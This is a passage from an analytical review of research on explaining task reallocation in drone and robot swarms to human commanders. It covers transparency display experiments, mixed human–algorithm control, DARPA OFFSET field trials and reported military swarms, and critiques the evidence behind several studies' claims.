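Videos 3 and 4 allow a comparison of brief and detailed explanations. According to the written descriptions, 64% of the crowd workers who saw the brief version were aware of both events and understood how the drones responded, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed version. Six of the seven experts were also aware of both drones' actions in the brief version.

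Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that a display should leave out operational details when several drones react at once. That is plausible, since the most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one expert had time to read about only one drone. But the evidence is thin. If the crowd workers were spread evenly, about 16 people watched each video, so the gap between 64% and 48% is only two or three people. Workload was no lower with the brief version. The paper also reports that only 25% of those who saw the detailed version recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. That switch was one of the two actions, so it is hard to see how 48% could have understood both.

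"Aware of both events" also has an odd meaning, because there was no mist, and a participant who read the label and believed it counted as aware. The 64% therefore measures how many people took in what the drones reported, including some who will have taken in false information.

Participants correctly reported an average of four details about the drones and their surroundings, whichever video they had seen. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four important pieces of information. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but they did not compare explanations with three, four and five pieces.

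The drones in this study changed only their own behaviour and never traded tasks. A label with one event and one response suits such changes well, since mist alone is enough to explain why a drone slows down. Such a label would not be enough to explain C's move after D's failure, because C's move also depended on B's.

### Whether explanations increased automation bias

In the first video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Of the crowd workers who saw this, 87.5% were aware of what the drone was doing, but they answered only 23% of the questions correctly. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person. Most viewers noticed the change and knew the stated reason for it, but couldn't judge whether the detection was correct.

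Agrawal and Cleland-Huang compare the 23% with the 62.5% for the correct report of mist and conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their study can't show this, because the display gave an explanation in all five videos. Without an explanation, people who saw the drone start to follow the object might have made the same mistake.

The two videos also differed in what viewers had to recognise. Ten comments about the first video mentioned difficulty making out objects in the camera picture, compared with one about the second. Some people may have believed the drone because they couldn't see well enough to contradict it. Most people (81%) looked at the picture or said they wanted to, but only about 20% looked at both pictures when two drones reported events at once. A better test would show the same false detection to one group with an explanation and to another without.

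*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes, describes two experiments by Wright and colleagues that did have an unexplained condition. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. A program called RoboLeader recommended route changes in one of three ways:

- It announced the recommendation without a reason.
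- It added a reason, such as dense fog ahead.
- It added the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but none about the new one. When RoboLeader gave a reason for its recommendations, participants were less complacent about accepting them and chose better routes, and their workload did not rise. Both benefits disappeared when the message also gave the age of the information. Participants who saw only the reason reported less trust in RoboLeader than those who saw no reason or saw both the reason and the age, even though they chose better routes.

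In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Reasons no longer helped, and they seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. A reason may be most useful when the person has little other information.

Explanations can therefore reduce or increase automation bias, depending on the message and the reader. The review suggests that including the report's age did harm because the wording was ambiguous. "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour" could mean that the report was an hour old or that the convoy would reach the fog in an hour. A swarm display should state the age of information unambiguously, as in "B's position is 40 seconds old".

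Another problem with Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's confidence threshold is that it withholds evidence whenever a drone is highly confident but wrong. In the brief version of the two-event mission, the drone that wrongly reported mist was highly confident, so the display left out the box with the camera frames. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang argue elsewhere in the paper that decisions that could endanger the mission should be explained in the most detail. That rule is safer because it doesn't rely only on the drone's estimate of its own accuracy.

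### Actions, reasons and projections

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to decide what a display should contain in 2014. Their model, situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT), borrows its three levels from Endsley:

| Level | What the display gives | Example for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, actions, goals and plans | C is flying to T2 |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | B has left T2 to cover T4 |
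| 3 | Projected outcome and its uncertainty | The team should score 47 if no other drone fails |

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while these levels describe what the display provides. A commander can see all three lines and still not understand why C moved. In the model, the levels are also independent, so a display could give a projection without a reason.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test with several vehicles. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and a program recommended a first and a second plan for every mission. Each participant did eight missions with the plans alone, eight with reasons added, and eight with reasons, projections and uncertainty.

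In three of every eight missions, the program was wrong because of something it hadn't accounted for, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the program's first choice would have been right five times out of eight. To do better, she had to recognise when the program had left out something she knew.

Participants made the best decisions when they had the most information. They were better at both following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so they hadn't simply become more trusting or more suspicious. Their workload and response time did not increase.

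A reason can help with such decisions because, unlike a recommendation alone, it shows what the program considered, so a person can see what is missing.

Stowers and colleagues replicated the experiment with slightly different conditions, starting with plans and reasons and adding first projections and then uncertainty. They later published work on a similar base-defence task, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). The 2018 review compares the replication with the original:

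| With the most information | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Best | Best |
| Response time | No increase | Longer |
| Workload | No increase | No increase |

The layout may explain the difference in response time. Mercado and colleagues used text, a pie chart and the vehicle symbols on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of the information to a separate area below the map, with text and sliding bars, so their participants probably had to spend more time reading and looking back and forth. The delay did little harm because the vehicles did not carry out a plan until someone had chosen it. Drones that reallocate their own tasks would already be acting on the new allocation while their commander read about it.

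In both experiments, each condition kept everything from the one before and added more, so the results can't show whether projections would have worked without reasons.

An experiment with a single simulated robot, which carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, suggests that projections help people understand a robot's reasoning as well as predict its behaviour. Selkowitz and colleagues interrupted participants with questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what it would do next. When the display showed projections as well as the robot's actions and reasons, participants gave better answers about both the future and the robot's reasoning, although the reasons on the display had not changed. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

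Few of these experiments tested understanding in this way. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department's research organisation and found that only one had measured situation awareness. The others used measures such as task performance, trust and workload. People generally performed better when they had the agent's reasons, but in some studies further information made their performance worse.

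Findings conflicted on how showing uncertainty affects usability. Participants in the study by Mercado and colleagues found the system more usable when it gave them both reasons and uncertainty information, but adding uncertainty information lowered usability ratings in the study by Stowers and colleagues. Bhaskara concludes that research has not yet established how much information operators need, or what kind.

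### Forecasts instead of reasons

A display can also give a forecast without reasons. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, tested such a display in HARIS, a browser-based simulator. Sixty participants each managed two missions, one with a forecast and one without. In each mission, drones had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes on a budget of £2,000. The simulator sent every free drone to the nearest delivery, and the participant decided only how many drones to use, up to ten.

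More drones finished the job sooner, but each added drone raised the cost by more than the one before. With n drones, the mission cost 0.1n² + 1.3 pounds per second. Six drones cost £1,764 for the full six minutes and seven cost £2,232, so a participant could afford seven for only part of the mission.

The forecast came from a mathematical model of the mission:

1. The model divides the area into eight regions and each battery's charge into five levels. It starts from the drones' current positions and charge.
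2. Drones move between regions and batteries run down after random delays, whose averages match the simulator.
3. The program simulates the rest of the mission many times and estimates the probability that every parcel arrives within a given time.
4. The display gives the time at which this probability reaches 99%, in green, yellow or red depending on whether it falls before, near or after the deadline.

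The buttons for adding and removing a drone also showed the expected change in cost and finishing time.

The display gives a cautious finishing time, which the drones would miss only once in a hundred missions if the model is accurate. They would usually finish earlier, so a participant who took the displayed time for the most likely one would add drones she didn't need.

With the forecast, 46 of the 60 participants delivered everything in time, compared with 29 without it. Spending per parcel was almost exactly the same, and workload ratings did not differ significantly. Participants without the forecast tended to add drones late in the mission, perhaps because they realised only then that they were behind.

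Abioye and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how the forecast's accuracy affected performance. The display might have helped just by reminding people of the deadline, or because people expected it to help.

### Random forecasts

To find out, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), recruited another 120 people and added a fake forecast. It took the current time and added a random number of seconds between 200 and 400, whatever the drones were doing. Half of the new participants compared it with no forecast and the other half with the real one:

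| Participants | Forecast | Finished in time | Average time | Average number of drones | Cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | None | 29 | 329 s | 5.79 | £52.85 |
| | Real | 46 | 314 s | 6.10 | £52.83 |
| Second 60 | None | 25 | 333 s | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| | Random | 46 | 302 s | 6.45 | £54.40 |
| Third 60 | Random | 49 | 297 s | 6.68 | £55.47 |
| | Real | 46 | 313 s | 6.29 | £53.51 |

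A forecast with no information about the mission helped as many people finish in time as the real forecast did. The two would have looked equally good if the team had compared only finishing rates.

But the random forecast was biased towards lateness. The deadline was 360 seconds, and every forecast lay at least 200 seconds in the future. At the start, one random forecast in five fell after the deadline. After a minute, half did, and after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, all did. For more than half of the available time, participants saw a forecast that they would be late, however many drones they added.

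On average, participants added drones, finished early and overspent, as someone who believed this warning would. Many may therefore have acted on a false forecast, so the result with random forecasts doesn't show that people ignored the content of forecasts. Abioye and colleagues found that participants in the second group sharply increased their number of drones around the 300-second mark and then reduced it, perhaps because they saw that the mission was nearly over and stopped believing the display.

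The best evidence that people used the forecast's content comes from comparing real forecasts with random ones. With the real forecast, participants used about 6% fewer drones and spent about 4% less per parcel. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in finishing time was not. A false alarm was enough to get the parcels delivered, but people seem to have used the real forecast to tell when they had enough drones and so avoid waste.

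Comparisons with the version that had no forecast are harder to interpret because that version also lacked the cost figures on the buttons. These figures were correct even when the forecast was random, so some of the improvement may have come from them. A fairer fake forecast would be early as often as late, such as one recorded from another participant's mission.

The budget was also too strict for the results to show much. In each pair of conditions, no more than 10 of the 120 missions met both the deadline and the £2,000 limit. When Abioye and colleagues allowed £2,200, the real forecast led to 35 successes, compared with 19 without a forecast. In the comparison with the random forecast, the real one led to 30 successes and the random one to 26.

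Abioye and colleagues also claim that workload was statistically equivalent with and without each kind of forecast, but none of their reported confidence intervals contains the difference it is supposed to describe. For the first 60 participants, the average ratings were 4.77 and 4.74, a difference of 0.03, but the reported interval runs from −0.32 to −0.281. They found no significant increase in workload, which is a weaker claim than equivalence. They also had to drop their trust questionnaire because the answers were too inconsistent, so the study can't show how far people believed the random forecast.

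The transparency experiments had no fake condition of this kind, so if people decided better when the display showed reasons, some of the benefit could have come from looking at the display more often. Mercado and colleagues' results are less open to this objection than the finishing rates in HARIS, because their participants had to accept some recommendations and reject others, and could not have worked out which through extra attention alone.

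In HARIS, one program allocated all the tasks and had perfect contact with the drones, so its forecasts didn't suffer from the missing and outdated information that a decentralised swarm would face. The forecasts also didn't show which drone was doing which task, so they could hide an exchange of tasks, as Walker's summary display could.

### What each message would let a commander decide

After D's failure, a display could send the commander any of these messages:

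| Message | Question it helps her answer |
|---|---|
| B to T4, C to T2 | Which drones have new tasks? |
| D has failed. B is covering T4, so C is taking T2 | Does the reason fit what I know? |
| No message from D for 40 seconds | Has D really failed? |
| Total 47, or 45 if you send C back | Should I override the drones? |

If she has only a few seconds and no other information, the last message is the most useful. Like the figures on the HARIS buttons, it shows the effect of a decision before she makes it. The second message takes longer to read, but she needs it if she knows something that the drones don't, as participants did in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. D's failure, the two moves and the effect of an override already make four pieces of information. If five drones had passed tasks along a chain, the full explanation would contain more than people could report in the study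 by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang.

Now suppose D is still working on T4 but has lost radio contact, and the other three have reacted as if it had failed. B is flying to T4, which D is already doing, and nobody is on T3. The true total is 52, and it would return to 65 if B and C went back to their old tasks.

The first message would still be correct, because it gives only B's and C's destinations. The second and fourth would be false, and the fourth would also give the commander a precise reason to leave a bad allocation alone. The third would be true and would show her that the drones had inferred the failure from D's silence. She could look for D on another drone's camera, or ask someone near T4, before accepting the change.

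## Experiments: commanders who can change the allocation

A commander who can move the drones herself may not need to know why they moved. If C's switch to T2 looks wrong, she can send C back to T3, see how the other drones adapt, and keep whichever plan she prefers. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of arrangement in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*.

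Their system is for "Silver" commanders, who make the tactical decisions in a disaster response, such as which areas drones should search. "Bronze" operators look after individual drones and may take one over at short notice. In the experiment, two people shared the Silver role. One watched the camera feeds and labelled targets. The other was the planner, whose job was closest to that of the commander in this report.

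### Fixing one drone and replanning the rest

The planner marks tasks on a map. A task is either a point for one drone to visit or a region for two drones to sweep. The drones divide the tasks using the max-sum algorithm, which takes into account travel time, priority and how well each drone suits the task. A simulated base station does the heavier part of the calculation, so the method is only partly decentralised. The planner sees the proposed paths and completion times, and can change the plan before starting it.

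With the four drones, an episode could go like this:

1. D drops out. The software removes it from the graph, the remaining agents exchange messages again, and max-sum proposes A on T1, B on T4 and C on T2, for a total of 47.
2. The commander has heard that someone may be at T3. She clicks on C and then on T3.
3. The software cuts C's list of options down to T3, which deletes C's links to all other tasks in the graph.
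4. Max-sum runs again and sends B back to T2, so the total is 45 and nobody covers T4.
5. She wanted B to stay on T4, so she fixes B there too. The total falls to 43, and T2 is now the abandoned task.

She touched only C in step 2, but B moved as well. Participants had the same experience. After replacing one drone by hand, they sometimes disagreed with what max-sum did with the others, and rearranged those by hand too.

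Each edit answers a what-if question, much as CMAoE does when it puts quality first. If the display showed the totals, the commander would see that her first edit lowered the total by two points and her second by two more. She still wouldn't know whether D had failed or only lost contact.

The commander's own orders also affect what the agents do later. Suppose she has fixed C on T3 and B then fails. The team would score 32 if C moved to T2, but C stays on T3 and the team scores 28. If she has forgotten her order, C will seem to be ignoring an obvious gap. A display should therefore mark C as "fixed by you".

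### Manual and mixed control compared

Twenty pairs recruited from university departments took part. Each pair supervised six simulated drones in four runs of up to ten minutes, looking for 20 hidden targets. In two runs, the planner assigned every drone by hand. In the other two, max-sum suggested assignments that the planner could change. With each method, the pair did one run without losses and then one in which three drones dropped out at unexpected times.

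| | Manual, no losses | Mixed, no losses | Manual, three lost | Mixed, three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments made by hand | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Planner's workload rating | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Mixed control saved effort. When drones dropped out, planners made 32 fewer mouse clicks on average than with manual control. But the pairs did not find significantly more targets. Max-sum only divides the tasks that people put on the map, and a person still has to spot the target in the camera picture.

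Ramchurn and colleagues nevertheless report better performance in replanning, mainly because pairs who lost drones completed an average of 5.9 tasks with mixed control and 2.6 without. This is weak evidence, because the standard deviation with mixed control was 8.1, so a few pairs probably completed very many tasks. The difference was also significant only for point tasks, not for all tasks together, and some participants used point tasks just to steer a drone along a route.

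They also report a lower workload with mixed control, but its rating was only 1.1 points lower than the other method's when drones dropped out, and 6.3 points higher when none did. The significant result was that drop-outs changed the gap between the two methods, which doesn't establish that mixed control was easier when drones dropped out. Every pair did the run without losses first, and performance declined over the session, so tiredness may account for some of the difference between the runs.

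### What the planners knew about max-sum

The display hid the agents' messages. Participants heard beforehand how max-sum generally works and that its plan might differ from theirs. Afterwards, one said, "It chooses the shortest path for each UAV to each task". This fairly describes part of the method but leaves out the comparison between drones. Someone who considered each drone separately would probably expect B to stay on T2 after D's failure, because T2 gives B its highest score.

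Participants were better at naming what max-sum left out. They noticed that it didn't account for their task priorities or avoid areas they had already searched. A commander who knows about these omissions knows where to look for mistakes in a plan. Some participants could also predict max-sum's behaviour well enough to exploit it. They sent two drones to an important area so that, if one dropped out, max-sum would reassign its task to the other.

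Still, some participants disagreed with the new allocations that followed a drop-out or a completed task. One watched the next allocation "just to make sure". Another wanted to tell the system in advance what to do if a particular drone dropped out, which would have made that reallocation predictable.

Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that participants understood the controls, and the interviews and the low number of manual assignments support this. The study did not test whether participants knew why a task had been reallocated. A planner who left a suggestion unchanged might have agreed with it, trusted it or not looked at it. When planners helped with the camera feeds, they lost sight of the map.

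The overrides are just as hard to interpret. In the 40 runs with mixed control, planners made roughly 210 assignments by hand. Some will have corrected a mistake, and others may have undone a good move that looked wrong. Rerunning the simulation from the same moment without the planner's change could have distinguished these cases.

### People who receive the new tasks

The same group also studied reallocation among people, in a game called AtomicOrchid. Players ran around a university campus with smartphones, rescuing virtual targets from a spreading virtual radioactive cloud. Each rescue needed two players with the right roles, such as a medic and a soldier. A planning agent told players whom to join and which target to fetch. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* that this planner was central, with one controller collecting all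 the information and sending out the tasks. The trials therefore show how people react to a changing allocation, but not to one that agents have negotiated.

The planner made a new plan whenever players completed a rescue or rejected a task. Jiang, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams*, analysed 51 instructions from two half-hour sessions with eight players each:

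| What the instruction required | Instructions | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new task for the same pair | 23 | 91% |
| A new partner after finishing a task | 10 | 50% |
| Dropping a task already under way | 18 | 22% |

Players pressed the reject button 11 times, and ten of those cases involved an interrupted task. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues also found that the two people the planner wanted to pair were 12 metres apart on average when players accepted and 86 metres apart when they rejected. The planner minimised travel but did not account for the awkwardness of abandoning a partner or the trouble of finding a new one.

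Rejecting a task usually worked for the player. In nine of the 11 cases, the next plan fitted the team they were already in, and in the other two they had to reject once more. But each rejection made the planner reassign everyone's tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute 6 of 25 replans to rejections, while Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues count 8 of 32 in the same sessions. By either count, players' rejections caused about a quarter of the replans, and the phone gave no reason for the new tasks. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) warn in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* that players elsewhere may see their tasks change "for unclear reasons".

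This could be confusing. Two players were walking to a target when the planner told them to split up, and both refused. Fifteen seconds later, the planner assigned one of them a new partner and target, and six seconds after that it changed both again. His companion, who received no new instruction, asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" Another team agreed to ignore the planner altogether.

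Players also misjudged what the reject button did. Some thought it would restore their previous task, and others thought it would find them a new partner for the same target. It barred the player from that target for a minute. Unlike the Silver planners, the players couldn't see the new plan before committing to the change, so they could influence the allocation without being able to predict the result.

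In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) tried to make rejections less disruptive by planning for them, so that the planner has an alternative ready if a player refuses a task. They report better results than existing methods in simulation and in pilot studies with people. Players would get a more acceptable task sooner, but they still wouldn't be told why it was assigned to them.

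### Giving headquarters the last word

In the sessions that Jiang and colleagues analysed, headquarters could only watch the planner and send text messages, and players followed 5 of the 16 messages that headquarters sent about tasks. Fischer and colleagues then ran two sessions in which headquarters decided when to replan and had to approve every instruction. It could reassign players by dragging them to other targets, or tick a box to keep an assignment during replanning. Players could still object, but only headquarters could change the task.

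| | Headquarters watched | Headquarters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of all targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Players accepted and completed a much larger share of their instructions when headquarters had approved them, but they did not rescue a larger share of the targets. Headquarters changed 11 of the planner's 45 proposals, so players never saw some of the instructions they might have refused. Fischer and colleagues also caution that the second trial had different players and a better phone display, which showed the task on a map.

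In one episode, the planner proposed a new target for two players who were already walking to another. The coordinator was surprised, then saw that one of them hadn't pressed "accept", so the planner had treated the pair as free. He ticked the box to keep their task, asked for another plan and approved it, all within 24 seconds of his first request. He could understand and correct the plan without a written explanation, because the screen showed that the player hadn't accepted the task.

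Another coordinator called the planner's first proposal "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud. Players completed only one of the three tasks, headquarters cancelled two assignments, and two players died in the game. The planner had used a forecast of the cloud, but the screen didn't show how the forecast affected its choice. Fischer and colleagues suggest that seeing the planner's reasoning might have discouraged the change. They also propose that the planner simulate an edited plan and warn of likely problems, which would give the coordinator an explanation when he needed it.

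Overriding the planner can also be right. In one of the earlier sessions, headquarters sent players to a target that the planner predicted the cloud would reach first. The planner's estimate of the players' running speed was too low, and they rescued the target. A commander can correct an allocation without an explanation if she has information that the agents lack. She needs an explanation when the allocation reflects something she has missed, and she often can't tell beforehand which situation she is in.

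Requiring approval for a plan doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. Headquarters sometimes approved proposals quickly and without discussion, which led to unnecessary changes of partner.

In *Human-UAV Teaming in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (2018), Alan, Liu and colleagues let commanders edit and approve paths for real drones and people on the ground in a simulated hostage rescue. Coordinating people through apps alone did not work very well, so the researchers added walkie-talkies for confirming plans and reacting to changes. A soldier with a radio can also ask a commander the reason for a plan, but the commander can answer only if she knows it.

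### How to test whether editing is enough

None of these studies asked commanders why a task had moved and checked their answers. The Silver simulator would suit such a test. Researchers could divide commanders into four groups, varying whether they can edit the allocation and whether they see a short reason for each reallocation. Every group would see the same prepared set of reallocations, each caused by a drone's failure, a lost radio link or a new task.

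After each reallocation, the simulator would pause, as in Endsley's test, and the commander would say what had changed, why, whether the change was right and what would happen next. Commanders who could edit the allocation would then try out changes for a few seconds and answer again. The researchers could check the answers about causes by rerunning the algorithm without the cause the commander named. As in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, some plans would have to be wrong for reasons that only the commander knew.

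If editing improved commanders' answers about causes as much as the written reasons did, it could replace those reasons. If it improved only their decisions about which plan to keep, it would still be useful, but they would be choosing between plans without knowing why the drones had changed them.

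## Field trials and military use

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran six field exercises with swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns where the army trains for urban combat. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, the programme, called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed to have small infantry units use large teams of robots, with algorithms turning a commander's intent into "swarm tactics".

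Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from studying the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

### One commander and 100 robots

Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. They worked in a closed room and saw the town as a 3D model in a virtual-reality headset. A commander gave orders called tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and could name the vehicles to use. If the commander did not, a central program called the dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the same arrangement, in which orders and position reports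 pass through the dispatcher. The vehicles planned their own routes but did not bid for tasks.

Tasks could still change hands without an order. When a drone's battery ran low, another drone could automatically take its place. DARPA had also put up printed tags that stood for enemies and explosives, some of which could knock a vehicle out of the exercise by Bluetooth. The vehicle then dropped its task and withdrew:

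| What happened | What a drone did | What a ground robot did |
|---|---|---|
| It finished its task | Flew back to the launch area | Waited where it was |
| A hostile tag knocked it out | Flew back to the launch area | Drove to a "medic", or to the launch area if it knew of none |

Drones also flew back for new batteries, so a drone's return could have any of three causes. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came on 16 November, while the commander was trying to work out whether the returning vehicles had finished or been knocked out, and what had happened to others stuck above the launch area. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed batteries.

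The display marked vehicles that were out of action, and a notification reported each loss. But the swarm had lost many vehicles soon after launch, and the commander had to combine all the reports. Ground robots were easier to interpret, because a finished one stayed where it was and a disabled one drove away. Designers could do something similar for drones, for example by having disabled ones return at a different height.

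### What the workload figures show

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds with an algorithm that used the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached the threshold for overload. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

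A third of the overload estimates came from 16 November, when important visitors watched the first 35 minutes and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible:

| 16 November | While visitors watched | After they left |
|---|---|---|
| Workload estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Estimates in overload | 70 (16.2%) | 57 (4.7%) |
| Average estimate (overload starts at 60) | 54.9 | 48.9 |

Vehicles often block each other when many launch together. The commander would normally wait for them to clear the jam, but stepped in sooner because of the visitors. Adams and colleagues attribute the overload in the first five minutes to the orders given to clear the jam and to launch more vehicles. This looks like a case of neglect benevolence, where waiting would have helped, although nobody tested whether the vehicles would have cleared the jam as quickly by themselves.

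The number of vehicles alone doesn't explain the workload. Similarly, small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy in the laboratory. On 17 November, radio failures kept every vehicle on the ground early in the midday shift, yet 76 workload estimates from that shift were in overload. The shift with the most vehicles, 140 real and 60 simulated, had no overload estimates, but both commanders worked together on it, so it is poor evidence for what one person can do.

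The estimates may also be too high or too low. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the team used an average from a model for the visual part of the workload. A commander scanning the whole town for a missing drone would therefore get the same visual score as one looking at nothing in particular. Stress seems to have raised some estimates. The algorithm sometimes rated the commander's physical effort as overload when the commander was not active enough for that.

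The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying. After the visitors left on 16 November, the team added 30 simulated vehicles to the 91 real ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the rest of the shift. This total is not the number moving at the same time. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher.

These results are good evidence that an expert can usually direct a large swarm without being overloaded. The team measured workload, stress and fatigue, so the results don't show whether the commanders knew why a vehicle had changed its task. The commanders had also helped build the system, so they probably knew how the dispatcher chose vehicles. A harder test would use an infantry officer with a few days' training.

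Another OFFSET team divided the work differently, among five roles that included a swarm commander, a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). The commander set the objectives and changed the plan but did not directly command the swarm. In such a team, the commander may depend on the operator to explain a reallocation, so a study would have to question both.

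### Military swarms in 2025 and 2026

Drones in newer military swarms may allocate tasks by a fixed rule or by negotiation, as in an auction. A fixed rule is easier to explain because its result depends on a few facts, whereas an auction's result depends on every drone's bids. Manufacturers seldom publish which method their swarms use.

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist, describes three systems that Ukrainian forces use or may be using:

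| System | What the operator does | What the drones do by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Pasika, by Sine Engineering | Picks the targets and orders each strike | Fly to an area and circle there |
| Swarmer | Finds a target with a scout drone | Two bombers attack it |
| Nemyx, by Auterion | Selects a target | Attack in order of priority, and replace a drone that is lost |

With Pasika, the operator decides which targets the drones strike and when, so there is little reallocation to explain. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says Nemyx does reallocate tasks. His description fits a fixed order of priority and an auction equally well.

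Swarmer's drones come closest to negotiating. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that they decide among themselves which one attacks first and when. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times said, "You set the target and they do the rest". The drones may be exchanging bids, or the nearest one may just go first.

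Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. These three factors would make a good contrastive explanation, such as "this drone, because the closer one would probably be shot down". But in their description, the operator assesses the images, confirms the target and decides whether to attack, and they don't mention her learning why the software selected one drone over another. They also report more than 100,000 combat missions with Swarmer's software, but they develop such systems themselves, so this figure is a manufacturer's claim.

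Large swarms that negotiate may still be some way off. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale.

Russian claims about drone swarms go further than the evidence. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cites a Russian defence ministry magazine, which claims that groups of Geran drones use algorithms to divide the roles of scout, decoy and attacker. TASS is a state news agency, and it offers no independent confirmation. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports that the Russian company Kronshtadt has since 2021 promoted swarms whose members would redistribute tasks and take over leadership from each other. CSIS found no public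 evidence that anyone had fielded these swarms, and Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to could not confirm their use.

British soldiers have begun testing a swarm of eight aircraft. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it and planned more for 2026 and 2027. Dstl had tested two versions, one by BlueBear and one by a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. Dstl didn't say in the announcement how the aircraft divide tasks or whether anyone tested the operators' understanding. These trials could still become more informative than OFFSET, because the operators are soldiers rather than the system's developers.

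### A reassignment that may not have happened

The US company Shield AI tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma in 2026 with one V-BAT drone, which relayed radio messages, and several Hornet drones made by Destinus. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that Hivemind received updates in flight, changed the flight paths and re-coordinated the formation. The article says a drone able to "redistribute tasks" is far more useful than one with a fixed plan, but this is a general comment, not a result of the test.

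InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), which is based on the Defence Blog article, presents the comment as a finding. It reports that Hivemind redistributed targets among the drones in the air without human involvement.

Shield AI (2026) makes a more modest claim about a later test in Spain. Its press release mentions target updates during the flight and a final manoeuvre that the aircraft carried out on an operator's command. It doesn't mention one aircraft taking over another's target. When a drone receives a new target from the ground, its task changes because someone sent that target. The published accounts therefore don't establish that the drones reassigned tasks among themselves in either test.

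### A simple rule that can mislead

A fixed rule should be easy for a commander to understand because it can be learned before the mission. Knowing the rule may still not be enough, as the reported behaviour of Russia's V2U shows. The V2U is an attack drone that can search for and select a target by itself.

According to The Straits Times, each V2U drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the job. But if a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it, it may go before its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

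The evidence for this rule is thin, and the article names no source for it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) recounts a report by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone and radio specialist, that seven V2Us formed a circle over a village in May 2025 before diving. He said the colours on their wings helped them recognise each other. Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether the drones can work as a swarm. In the version in Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, only one of the seven had coloured markings. CSIS says coordination by wing markings fits what observers saw, but calls this interpretation "inferential".

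The V2U may not work this way, but such a rule can mislead even someone who knows it perfectly. Suppose drones A to D start on tasks T1 to T4 in that order, for a total of 65. If a drone can't see the one ahead, it takes over that drone's task, and all the drones behind it move up as well.

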